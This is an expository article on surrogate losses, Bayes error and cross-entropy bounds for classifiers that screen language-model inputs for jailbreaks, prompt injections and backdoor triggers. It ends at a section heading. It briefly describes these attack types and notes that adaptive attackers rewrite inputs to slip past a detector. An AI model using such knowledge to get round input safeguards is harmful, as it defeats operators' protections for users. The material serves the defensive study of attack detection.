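# Surrogate losses and Bayes error in classifiers that separate attack inputs from benign ones

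## The classification problem and the lowest error possible

Companies that run language models often screen inputs with a classifier, which either lets each one through to the model or flags it as an attack. The attack may be a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round the model's safety training), a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a document that the model will read), or a backdoor trigger (a phrase that sets off behaviour someone planted in the model during training).

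The operator wants a classifier that makes few mistakes, but training minimises a smooth function called a surrogate loss instead of the error rate. This is because a small change to the classifier's parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so counting mistakes doesn't show the training algorithm which changes to make. Even ideal training would leave some mistakes, since an attacker and an ordinary user can send exactly the same text. The lowest error rate any classifier can reach is called the Bayes error. Statistical learning theory has long studied how the surrogate loss, the error rate and the Bayes error constrain one another.

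### Inputs, labels and mistakes

Let X be an input drawn at random from a system's traffic, and let Y be its label: +1 for an attack input, −1 for a benign one. The prevalence, π, is the share of all inputs that are attacks. A classifier gives each input a numerical score, f(x), and flags the input when the score is above a threshold. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) sets up jailbreak detection in this form, with a detector that classifies each prompt as benign or malicious before it reaches the language model. The dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, so its prevalence is about 17%, which very few real services would reach.

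A classifier can go wrong by flagging a benign input or by missing an attack. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. The error rate, also known as the 0-1 risk, combines them:

error rate = π × (false negative rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate)

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Anthropic describes this tradeoff for the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5. It widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of benign and low-risk requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. As a result, the classifiers block more harmless requests, but the company is more confident that they also block harmful ones.

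"Adversarial" has two meanings in this field. It can describe a class of inputs that someone wrote to make a language model misbehave, which the classifier has to recognise much as a spam filter recognises spam. It can also describe an opponent who knows about the classifier and rewrites an input until it passes. The error rate and the Bayes error are defined for a fixed distribution of inputs, so they suit the task of recognising a class. An opponent who reacts to the classifier changes the distribution, so that problem needs a different measure, adversarial risk. Piet and colleagues let the mix of prompts drift over time, but they explicitly assume that the attacker either does not know of the detector or does not craft prompts to evade it.

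### The probability that an input is an attack

Everything about the lowest possible error depends on one function:

η(x) = P(Y = +1 | X = x)

The function η(x) is the true probability that an input with content x is an attack. It is the fraction of attacks among all the times exactly the text x arrives. The average of η over all inputs equals the prevalence of attacks.

Whether η can take values other than 0 and 1 depends on what the label records. If a written rule about the text alone settles the label, η is always 0 or 1. If the label records what the sender was trying to do, the text may not settle it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI gave the model o3 two requests for the same calculation about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded version in full and refused the version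 that sounded more malicious. A fireworks crew, a physics student or somebody building a bomb could have sent the neutral version. The researchers also concede that judgements of intent are somewhat subjective, so the labels themselves are noisy.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built 115 sets of prompts that keep the underlying task the same and vary only the apparent intent, from benign through ambiguous to malicious. Each ambiguous prompt has a plausible innocent use and a plausible misuse. Four human annotators checked the prompts and accepted the ambiguous ones as properly ambiguous 97.8% of the time. This suggests that the uncertainty comes from the text itself and not just from careless labeling. The result doesn't show how common such prompts are, because they were constructed deliberately.

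Jailbreaks differ from harmful requests, but classifying them poses the same difficulty. Novelists set up role-play scenes with a chatbot, and so do people trying to get it to break its rules.

### The Bayes classifier

If η were known exactly, the best rule would be to flag x when η(x) is above 1/2 and let it through otherwise. This rule is called the Bayes classifier. In their textbook *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) consider each input separately to prove that no classifier has a lower probability of error.

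Fix an input x. A classifier that flags it is wrong whenever the input is benign, which happens with probability 1 − η(x). A classifier that lets it through is wrong with probability η(x). There is no third option, and tossing a coin between the two only gives an average of them. So the chance of a mistake at x is at least the smaller of the two numbers, and the Bayes classifier achieves exactly that at every x. Averaging over all inputs gives the Bayes error:

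Bayes error = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))]

By the same argument, if a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier at x, its chance of a mistake there is higher than the Bayes classifier's by |2η(x) − 1|. Its excess error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds the Bayes error, is the average of this increase over all inputs, counting the increase as zero where the two classifiers agree. Disagreement therefore adds almost no error where η is close to 1/2 and much more where η is close to 0 or 1.

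The Bayes error depends on the distribution of inputs and labels and on what information the classifier is given. Devroye and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up course in which a student passes or fails depending on television, beer and an unobservable third factor. The Bayes error is 2.00% when television and beer are both known, 2.24% when only television is known, and 2.96% when neither is known. Discarding information never lowers the Bayes error. A classifier given an account's history as well as its latest message may therefore have a lower Bayes error than one given only the message.

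Nobody knows η for real traffic, so nobody can compute the Bayes error from its definition. Devroye and colleagues also show that for any sample size and any method of estimating it from data, there is some distribution on which the estimate is arbitrarily poor.

### An example with 10,000 inputs

In an invented example, a service receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, so π is 1%. The classifier can distinguish only three kinds of input: ordinary traffic (kind A), ambiguous inputs such as the role-play openings that both novelists and attackers write (kind B), and unmistakable attacks such as jailbreak templates copied word for word (kind C). The counts give the exact share of each kind in the traffic, with no sampling error.

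| Kind | Inputs | Attacks | Benign | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,800 | 10 | 9,790 | 0.001 |
| B | 150 | 40 | 110 | 0.267 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

Only kind C has η above 1/2, so the Bayes classifier flags only C. It misses 50 attacks and makes no other mistakes, so the Bayes error is 0.5%.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Benign inputs flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100 | 0 | 1.0% |
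| Flag C (Bayes classifier) | 50 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Flag B and C | 10 | 110 | 1.2% |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,900 | 99.0% |

The classifier with the lowest possible error rate misses half the attacks, which may seem odd to anyone who has to defend a system. Flagging B as well would catch 90 attacks out of 100, but would give a higher error rate than having no classifier at all. The formula for excess error also shows that flagging B raises the error rate by 0.7 percentage points, which is B's share of traffic (1.5%) multiplied by |2 × 0.267 − 1|, or 0.467.

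The Bayes classifier behaves this way because it minimizes the error rate, which counts missed attacks and false alarms equally. An operator who thinks a missed attack is worse should give it more weight, which moves the cut-off on η away from 1/2. Operators seem to share this view. For example, Anthropic distinguishes cybersecurity requests that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from dual-use requests with real defensive applications, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but its safeguards on Claude's Opus and Sonnet models block both.

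If information beyond the text separated the 40 attacks in B from the 110 benign inputs in the example, the best possible classifier would misclassify only the 10 attacks in A, and the Bayes error would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%.

### Bayes error as overlap

The Bayes error also measures how much the attacks and the benign inputs overlap. Write p₊(x) for the probability of seeing x among attacks, and p₋(x) for its probability among benign inputs. When the two classes are equally common, an input is "x and an attack" with probability ½p₊(x), and "x and benign" with probability ½p₋(x). The best classifier gets the smaller of these wrong, so

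Bayes error = ½ Σ min(p₊(x), p₋(x))

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, goes from here with an identity that holds for any two numbers: min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2. Since p₊ and p₋ each sum to 1, the first part contributes exactly 1, and the result is

Bayes error = ½ (1 − TV), with TV = ½ Σ |p₊(x) − p₋(x)|

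TV is the total variation distance between the attack and benign distributions. It is 0 when the two are identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing and the Bayes error is 50%. It is 1 when they never overlap, and the Bayes error is then 0. TV is also the largest difference any classifier can achieve between the share of attacks it catches and the share of benign inputs it flags.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) includes an example in which the classifier's input is a single number. This number is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for one class and s for the other. If the classes are equally common, the best threshold is s/2, and the Bayes error is about 31% for s = 1, 16% for s = 2 and 2.3% for s = 4.

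For classes of unequal size, Nielsen's version puts the prevalence inside the distance:

Bayes error = ½ − ½ Σ |π p₊(x) − (1 − π) p₋(x)|

The difference matters in practice because people often build test sets with as many attacks as benign inputs. In the 10,000-input example, kind B accounts for 40% of attacks and 1.1% of benign inputs, so it is 36 times as common among attacks. On a balanced test set, the Bayes classifier therefore flags it. The total variation distance is 0.889 and the Bayes error is 5.6%. In the actual traffic there are 99 benign inputs for every attack, so flagging a kind reduces the error only if the kind is more than 99 times as common among attacks. B is not, so the Bayes classifier doesn't flag it, and the Bayes error is 0.5%. Changing only the ratio of attacks to benign inputs changes both the best decision and the lowest possible error.

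### Why training cannot simply minimise mistakes

In practice a training algorithm has no access to η, only to labelled examples and a classifier family, which is the set of functions it can choose from, such as all linear functions of some features. The obvious approach is to pick the function that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot minimize the error rate directly. It works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. But a tiny change in the parameters moves every score only a tiny amount, and unless an input's score crosses the threshold, every decision stays the same, and so does the number of mistakes. As a function of the parameters, the error rate therefore has zero slope except at sudden jumps. Cho (2025) writes in *Machine Learning*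 that there is almost no signal to show which way to adjust the parameters, so the only recourse is to try many settings and keep the best.

Finding the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard even among linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Ben-David (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, contrasts this with the usual surrogate losses, which an algorithm can minimise in polynomial time. *Supervised Classification* (2017), an overview of the subject, adds that accepting an approximately best classifier does not necessarily make the problem easier.

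Researchers are still looking for ways to minimise the error rate more directly. Gomez, Wang and Tang (2026), in *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections*, replace the hard yes-or-no decision with a smooth operation that preserves the order of the scores, so that gradients can pass through it. Their method still minimises an approximation to the error rate.

### The margin and four surrogate losses

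The usual surrogates depend on a single quantity. Shift the score so that the threshold sits at zero, and define the margin of an example as

m = y · f(x)

The margin is positive when the decision is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size is the score's distance from the threshold. For example, a score of 2 gives a margin of 2 for an attack and −2 for a benign input. The 0-1 loss counts mistakes, so it is 0 for positive margins and 1 for negative ones. It is also 1 at zero, since a tie counts as a mistake. A surrogate loss replaces this step function with a function φ(m) of the margin m that has a usable slope where the classifier is wrong. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) lists the four standard choices, shown here with their values at a few margins.

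| Loss | φ(m) | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if m ≤ 0, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−m)) | 3.07 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The logistic loss is cross-entropy written in terms of the margin m. If the classifier converts its score f(x) into a probability of attack, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), then the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label, equals ln(1 + e^(−m)). Switching to base 2 only rescales the loss so that it equals 1 at a margin of zero.

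The other three losses differ in ways that matter for noisy data. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is zero once an example's margin reaches 1. The exponential loss, used in the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, is very large for confident mistakes. If an annotator wrongly marks an attack as benign and the classifier scores it at 6, the example adds about 403 to the total under this loss, compared with 8.7 under the logistic loss and 7 under the hinge loss. The squared loss penalises even correct answers when their margin exceeds 1, and at a margin of 3 it is 4.

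All four losses are convex, meaning their graphs never bend downwards. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) point out in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that if the score is linear in the parameters, the average loss is also convex in them, so convex optimisation methods can find its lowest value. Neural networks don't have this guarantee, but training can still follow the slope of the loss.

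All four surrogate losses are at least as large as the 0-1 loss everywhere. The average surrogate loss on a set of examples is therefore at least the share of those examples that the classifier gets wrong. If the average base-2 logistic loss is 0.09, the classifier gets at most 9% of the examples wrong.

The bound holds in only one direction, and it does not rank classifiers by error rate. A classifier that gives every example a margin of 0.1 makes no mistakes, yet its average logistic loss is 0.93 because all its scores are close to the threshold. Another classifier that gives 99% of examples a margin of 3 and the remaining 1% a margin of −1 is wrong on 1% of inputs, but its average loss is only 0.09. Minimizing the logistic loss would select the second classifier, even though it makes more mistakes.

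## What a cross-entropy value says about the Bayes error

A developer can measure a trained classifier's average cross-entropy on held-out examples, which are labelled inputs not used in training. This value gives an upper bound on both the classifier's error rate and the Bayes error. It does not give a lower bound on the Bayes error, because a bad classifier can have a high cross-entropy even when the Bayes error is low.

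### Every mistake costs at least one bit

Suppose a classifier reports a probability q(x) that input x is an attack, and flags x when q(x) is above 1/2. Because the base-2 logistic loss is never below the 0-1 loss, each mistake costs at least one bit, and averaging over all traffic gives

Bayes error ≤ error rate ≤ L

where L is the classifier's expected cross-entropy in bits.

Most training software reports the loss in nats, so the developer has to divide it by ln 2, about 0.693, to convert it to bits before using the bound. A reported loss of 0.05 nats is 0.072 bits, so the error rate is at most 7.2%, not 5%.

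The bound on the error rate also depends on the threshold of 1/2. If an operator flags only inputs with a reported attack probability above 90%, a missed attack can have a loss of only 0.15 bits, so the bound rises to 6.6 times the cross-entropy.

L is an average over future traffic, and the loss on the training examples can be far below it. A large network can memorise its training labels and bring its training loss close to zero even if the labels were assigned by coin toss, which makes the Bayes error 50%. Held-out examples avoid this problem but leave sampling error. Suppose the classifier never reports a probability below 0.1% or above 99.9%, so that the loss on any example is at most 10 bits. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expectation, then guarantees with 95% confidence that L is at most 0.12 bits above the average loss on 10,000 held-out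 examples. With a million examples, the margin is 0.012 bits. Inequalities that take the variance of the losses into account usually give a smaller margin when most losses are tiny.

### Splitting cross-entropy into two parts

At a single input, write η for the true probability of attack and q for the reported one. The expected loss there is

η log₂(1/q) + (1 − η) log₂(1/(1 − q)) = h(η) + KL(η ‖ q)

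The first term on the right, h(η) = η log₂(1/η) + (1 − η) log₂(1/(1 − η)), is the binary entropy. It is 0 when η is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at η = 1/2. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, η log₂(η/q) + (1 − η) log₂((1 − η)/(1 − q)). It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals η. Averaging over all inputs gives

L = H(Y|X) + E[KL(η(X) ‖ q(X))]

H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. It depends only on the traffic, so training the classifier can change only the KL term.

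Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the classifier reports the true probability. Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, show that the expected value of every proper loss is the sum of its lowest attainable value and a divergence between the true and reported probabilities. For the squared difference between the label (1 or 0) and the reported probability q, these two parts are η(1 − η) and (η − q)², where η is the true probability that the label is 1.

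The invented service with 10,000 inputs had 9,800 of kind A (η = 0.001), 150 of kind B (η = 0.267) and 50 of kind C (η = 1). Its conditional entropy is 0.98 × 0.0116 + 0.015 × 0.837 + 0.005 × 0, or about 0.024 bits. Here is how four classifiers would do on it.

| Classifier | Reports for A, B, C | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL part (bits) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.001, 0.267, 1 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.5% |
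| Cannot tell B from C | 0.001, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.031 | 0.007 | 1.0% |
| Reports the prevalence | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 1.0% |
| Timid | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.740 | 0.716 | 0.5% |

The timid classifier makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier, but its cross-entropy is about 30 times higher. Almost all of its loss comes from assigning probabilities too close to 1/2.

The classifier that cannot tell B from C has a different fault. Its outputs are correct given what it can distinguish, since 90 of the 200 inputs in B and C are attacks, but it has discarded information that would have separated the two. A probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, can have the same fault if the activations no longer carry some detail of the prompt. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) distinguishes the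 two faults by plotting the information in a network's representations against the error of its decision rule over the course of training. The main shortcoming the researchers identify is that the analysis studies one type of error at a time, while ordinary training losses reduce false positives and false negatives together.

### From conditional entropy to the Bayes error

If H(Y|X) were known, it would confine the Bayes error to a range. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, prove the upper end by comparing two curves. The lowest chance of a mistake at an input is min(η, 1 − η), which rises in a straight line from 0 at η = 0 to 1/2 at η = 1/2 and then falls back. Half the binary entropy, h(η)/2, passes through the same three points (0, 1/2 and 0 again) but bulges upwards between them. So min(η, 1 − η) ≤ h(η)/2 at every input, and averaging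 gives

Bayes error ≤ H(Y|X)/2

This halved an earlier bound by Alfréd Rényi, but others had already reached the result. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) credits Kovalevskij with the first such upper bound in 1965 and lists several independent derivations between 1966 and 1970.

The lower end comes from Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano proposed in 1952. Let A = min(η(X), 1 − η(X)), so that the Bayes error is the average of A. Because the entropy curve bends downwards, the average of h(A) is at most h of the average of A. Hence H(Y|X) ≤ h(Bayes error), or

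Bayes error ≥ h⁻¹(H(Y|X))

where h⁻¹ gives the error rate between 0 and 1/2 whose binary entropy is the stated number.

| H(Y\|X) in bits | Lowest possible Bayes error | Highest possible Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 5% |
| 0.024 | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.09% | 0.5% |

As the entropy falls, the range of possible Bayes errors narrows in absolute terms, but the ratio of its upper end to its lower end grows from about 2 at 0.5 bits to almost 6 at 0.01 bits.

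Neither bound can be improved using the entropy alone. *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability* (Feder and Merhav, 1994) describes the cases in which each bound is exact. Fano's bound is exact when every input is equally uncertain. The upper bound is exact when both classes are equally likely for some inputs and the classifier can be certain about all the rest. Two services can therefore have the same conditional entropy but Bayes errors that differ by a factor of five.

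In the 10,000-input example, an entropy of 0.024 bits puts the Bayes error between about 0.24% and 1.2%. The true value is 0.5%. The upper bound is useless here, since flagging nothing already achieves an error rate of 1%. For the Bayes error to reach 1.2%, 2.4% of inputs would have to be equally likely to be attacks or benign. Those inputs alone would make 1.2% of the traffic attacks, but only 1% of the traffic is attacks. Most of the gap between the upper bound and the true value comes from kind A. Its inputs contribute 0.1 percentage points to the Bayes error and 0.57 to the bound, because the entropy of a rare event is much larger than its probability.

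More generally, half the entropy is below the error rate of flagging nothing only when the entropy is less than twice the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, the entropy must be below 0.02 bits, so in the example this bound could not show that screening reduces the error rate, even for a classifier that reported every probability perfectly.

Tighter bounds on the Bayes error require more than the single number H(Y|X). *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) lists several, including a lower bound by Poor and Verdú that uses the whole distribution of the uncertainty across inputs, not just its mean, H(Y|X).

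### What low and high values prove

A developer can measure L but not H(Y|X). The KL part is never negative, so H(Y|X) ≤ L, and combining this with the Hellman–Raviv bound gives

Bayes error ≤ H(Y|X)/2 ≤ L/2

A low held-out cross-entropy therefore shows that the Bayes error is low, subject to the sampling allowance, whatever the kind of classifier and however the developer trained it. If the expected cross-entropy is 0.1 bits, some classifier makes mistakes on at most 5% of inputs. The classifier with that cross-entropy may still be wrong on up to 10%, because the factor of a half applies only to the best possible decisions.

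Fano's lower bound on the Bayes error is not valid when L replaces the conditional entropy, because L is only an upper bound on that entropy. For example, applying the inverse entropy function to the timid classifier's L of 0.74 bits would give a Bayes error of at least 21%, when the true value is 0.5%.

A high cross-entropy does not prove that attacks and benign inputs are inseparable. The classifier may have been too small, badly trained, or missing a useful feature. The classes might also be separable only by a computation too long for anyone to run.

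More data with only one label per prompt may not reveal the Bayes error. Suppose a service never receives the same prompt twice. In one case, a fair coin decides each label, so the Bayes error is 50%. In another, every possible prompt has a fixed label, but the labels follow no pattern, so the Bayes error is zero. A finite set of labelled prompts would look the same in both cases, and any classifier trained on it would do no better than chance on new prompts. Distinguishing the two cases requires either repeated labels for the same prompt or an assumption that similar prompts have similar values of η.

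The Bayes error is a fixed property of the traffic, so training cannot change it. Training lowers L, and with it the upper bound L/2, but that bound can never drop below H(Y|X)/2. In the example, this limit is 1.2%, more than twice the true Bayes error. It is therefore misleading to say, as some people do, that minimising cross-entropy "bounds the Bayes risk". The term "Bayes risk" is also ambiguous. Reid and Williamson use it for the lowest attainable value of whichever loss is being used, so it means the Bayes error for the 0-1 loss and H(Y|X) for cross-entropy. Training does approach H(Y|X) when it goes well.

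*On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018) proves that the KL divergence, multiplied by a suitable constant, is an upper bound on the divergence associated with any smooth, proper and convex loss. For the squared loss, for example, (η − q)² is at most half the KL divergence in nats. Minimising cross-entropy therefore minimises an upper bound on the excess loss for each of these losses. The theorem bounds only the excess above the minimum, not the minimum itself. It also doesn't cover the 0-1 loss, which is not smooth, so relating excess error to excess cross-entropy requires a separate argument.

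### The balanced case and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

When attacks and benign inputs are equally common, the lowest cross-entropy has a neat form that parallels the total variation formula for the Bayes error. Let r(x) = ½(p₊(x) + p₋(x)) be the overall probability of x. Then η(x) = p₊(x)/(2r(x)), and a classifier that reports η has an expected loss, in nats, of

½ Σ p₊(x) ln(2r(x)/p₊(x)) + ½ Σ p₋(x) ln(2r(x)/p₋(x))

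Each logarithm contains a factor of 2. Taking it out contributes ln 2 in total, and what remains is minus the average KL divergence of the two classes from their mixture r. That average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, so

lowest cross-entropy = ln 2 − JS(p₊, p₋)

If the two distributions are identical, JS is 0 and the best loss is ln 2 (one bit), which a classifier achieves by always outputting a probability of 1/2. If they don't overlap, JS is ln 2 and the best loss is 0.

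Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009), in *On surrogate loss functions and f-divergences*, show that this is one case of a general rule. For any loss that depends on the margin, the lowest attainable value is the negative of some measure of the distance between the classes. The hinge loss corresponds to total variation, the exponential loss to the Hellinger distance, and the logistic loss to capacitory discrimination, which is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For classes of unequal size, as *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk* (2016) sets out, the logistic loss corresponds to the mutual information between input and label, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label. In the example it is 0.057 bits, the gap in cross-entropy between the classifier that reports the prevalence and the one that reports the true probabilities.

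On a balanced test set built from the same three kinds of input, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.722 bits and the lowest cross-entropy is 0.278 bits. The balanced Bayes error must therefore lie between 4.8% and 13.9%, and its true value is 5.6%. In the real traffic, attackers and ordinary users write the same things as in the test set, but attacks are rarer and the lowest cross-entropy is only 0.024 bits. A cross-entropy measured on a balanced benchmark therefore doesn't directly bound the Bayes error of a service where attacks are rare.

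The features with the lowest cross-entropy also may not have the lowest Bayes error. Suppose a developer is choosing between two sets of features for balanced data. With the first set, η is 0.11 or 0.89 for every input, so the lowest achievable cross-entropy is 0.5 bits and the Bayes error is 11%. With the second set, η is 0 or 1 for 60% of inputs and 0.5 for the other 40%, so the lowest achievable cross-entropy is 0.4 bits and the Bayes error is 20%. A developer who picked features by cross-entropy would choose the second set and get nearly twice as many errors. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable for the logistic and exponential losses when the features are chosen along with the classifier during training. The hinge loss does not have this problem.

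### Estimating the Bayes error from neighbours

Some methods try to estimate the Bayes error itself. The oldest gives each input the label of its nearest neighbour among the labelled examples. With unlimited data, the neighbour is so close that it has practically the same η. The prediction is wrong when the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). Thomas Cover and Peter Hart used this in 1967 to show that, in the limit, the nearest-neighbour error R lies between the Bayes error and twice the Bayes error. More exactly, for two classes,

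(1 − √(1 − 2R))/2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ R

In the 10,000-input example, R would be 0.79%, which puts the Bayes error between 0.39% and 0.79%. This range is tighter than the one the entropy gives, and its upper end is below the error rate of flagging nothing.

Security researchers have used the lower bound to limit how well an attacker can do. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) applies it to website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper guesses from encrypted traffic which site someone is visiting. The attacker runs the classifier, so the defender wants the Bayes error to be high. But the guarantee holds only as the number of examples goes to infinity. With finite data, a poor nearest-neighbour classifier inflates the estimate and makes the defence look stronger than it is.

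In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) tested how much data it takes to estimate the Bayes error. They ran 2,500 simulations for each of many artificial problems with a known Bayes error, ranging from two simple clusters to concentric spheres. They compared nearest-neighbour estimates with estimates based on a graph connecting the examples and with estimates that model the density of each class. Their target was for 95% of an estimator's errors to fall within a range less than 5 percentage points wide. Nearest neighbours did best overall but needed at least 1,000 examples per class to meet the target, and 2,500 per class with only four features. With more features, other estimators did better than nearest neighbours, but they also kept missing the target.

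These results are discouraging for attack detection. On one problem with 20 features and 1,000 examples per class, 95% of a nearest-neighbour estimator's errors ranged from an underestimate of 0.3 points to an overestimate of 10.4. Even estimates from running the Bayes classifier on samples of that size were off by up to about 1.9 points through chance alone. A screening service may have a Bayes error below one point, and text classifiers commonly use hundreds or thousands of features.

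One remedy is to measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pre-trained model produces to represent a text or an image. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) takes this approach, though it describes estimation from finite data as inherently difficult. A good embedding places similar inputs close together, so an input's neighbours become informative about its class with less data. But the embedding may also discard details that separate the classes. The method then estimates the Bayes error of the embedding, which can be higher than that of the original inputs.

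### Estimating the Bayes error from soft labels

The other main approach uses soft labels, which are direct estimates of η, the probability that an input is an attack. One example is the share of annotators who call the input an attack. Given exact values η₁, …, ηₙ for n randomly chosen inputs, the average of min(ηᵢ, 1 − ηᵢ) is an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error, and with 10,000 inputs it is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't use the inputs themselves, so the number of features doesn't matter, and a company could publish the soft labels without revealing its users' messages.

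Exact values are not available, and a few annotators per input give a biased estimate. With one annotator, the share who call an input an attack is always 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is always zero. With five independent annotators who each call a kind B prompt an attack with probability 0.267, the expected minimum of the two label shares is 0.234, which is still too low. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that with m annotators this bias falls like 1/m for inputs with η well away from 1/2, but only like 1/√m near 1/2. They apply their bound to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, which they divide into animals and everything else. With about 50 labels for each of 10,000 images, the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points. The best previous bound was 55.7 points.

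The formula also assumes that annotators' answers are draws from the true η, and in the same dataset they were not. The people who supplied the soft labels saw shrunken images, whereas the original labels came from a process that began with full-size ones. The estimated Bayes error exceeded the 0.05% test error of an existing image classifier, which a correct estimate should do only by chance. Soft labels for suspected jailbreaks could similarly measure uncertainty about a different question if annotators disagree about what the policy forbids, or see one message when the classifier receives the whole conversation.

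Ushio and colleagues try to correct distorted soft labels by calibration, which adjusts the labels so that, for example, about 30% of the inputs labelled 30% are positive. Calibration alone does not make the estimated Bayes error accurate. If the classes are equally common and perfectly separable, labelling every input 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimate of 50% when the true Bayes error is zero. The classifier that could not tell B from C was also calibrated, and its probabilities would give an estimate of 1.0% instead of 0.5%.

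Isotonic calibration sorts the examples by soft label and then finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the true labels, one per example. Assuming that the distorted soft labels rank the inputs in the same order as η, the estimate converges to the Bayes error as the number of examples n grows. Its error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), so using eight times as many examples roughly halves it.

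The researchers tested ten calibration methods on six real datasets. One dataset contained 32,829 conference submissions, with reviewers' average scores as soft labels and the final decisions as true labels. The true Bayes error of these datasets is unknown, so the researchers added known amounts of label noise and checked whether each estimate rose by the right amount. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, were among the best methods on most datasets. Beta calibration did many times worse on several.

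If a company ran this procedure with its screening classifier's scores as the soft labels, the result would equal the lowest error rate that any single threshold on those scores achieves on the sample. That rate equals the Bayes error only if the classifier ranks inputs correctly. If the classifier scores a new kind of jailbreak below ordinary traffic, the estimate counts those attacks as unavoidable errors, even though another classifier might catch all of them.

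## How a lower surrogate loss forces a lower error rate

Good training brings a classifier's expected loss close to the lowest value any classifier could reach, which for cross-entropy is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). A classifier could conceivably approach this minimum without its error rate approaching the Bayes error, the lowest possible error rate. Each mistake has a loss of at least one bit, so the error rate can't exceed the expected cross-entropy in bits, but this bound is too loose to rule out such a gap. If the conditional entropy is 0.5 bits, the bound allows an error rate of 50% even at the lowest possible cross-entropy.

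In 2006, Bartlett and colleagues identified exactly which surrogate losses lead a classifier to the Bayes error and calculated how much excess error is possible for a given excess loss. For cross-entropy, the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess loss in nats. Both excesses are measured against the best of all possible functions, so the excess loss may never get near zero if the classifier family is restricted.

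### A condition at each input

Fix an input whose probability of being an attack is η, and suppose the classifier gives it the score s. The margin is s if the input turns out to be an attack and −s if it is benign, so the expected surrogate loss at this input is

C(s) = η φ(s) + (1 − η) φ(−s)

Let H(η) be the lowest value of C over all scores. For the logistic loss in nats, this is the binary entropy. Let H⁻(η) be the lowest value over scores that give the wrong decision, with a score of exactly zero counted as wrong. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if

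H⁻(η) > H(η) whenever η ≠ 1/2

Forcing the wrong decision always raises the lowest attainable expected loss. For the exponential loss at an input with η = 0.8, the best score is ½ ln 4, or about 0.69, which gives an expected loss of 0.8. The best score on the wrong side is zero, which gives an expected loss of 1. A wrong decision at this input therefore raises the expected loss at least 0.2 above its minimum.

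A classification-calibrated loss need not produce well-calibrated probabilities. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, but its ideal score is +1 for every input with η between 1/2 and 1, so one can't tell from the score whether η is 0.51 or 0.99.

No weaker condition would be enough. Suppose a loss fails the condition at η = 0.6 and every input to a service has that η. Scores on the wrong side can then bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to its minimum while the error rate stays at 60%, above the Bayes error of 40%.

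### The test for convex losses

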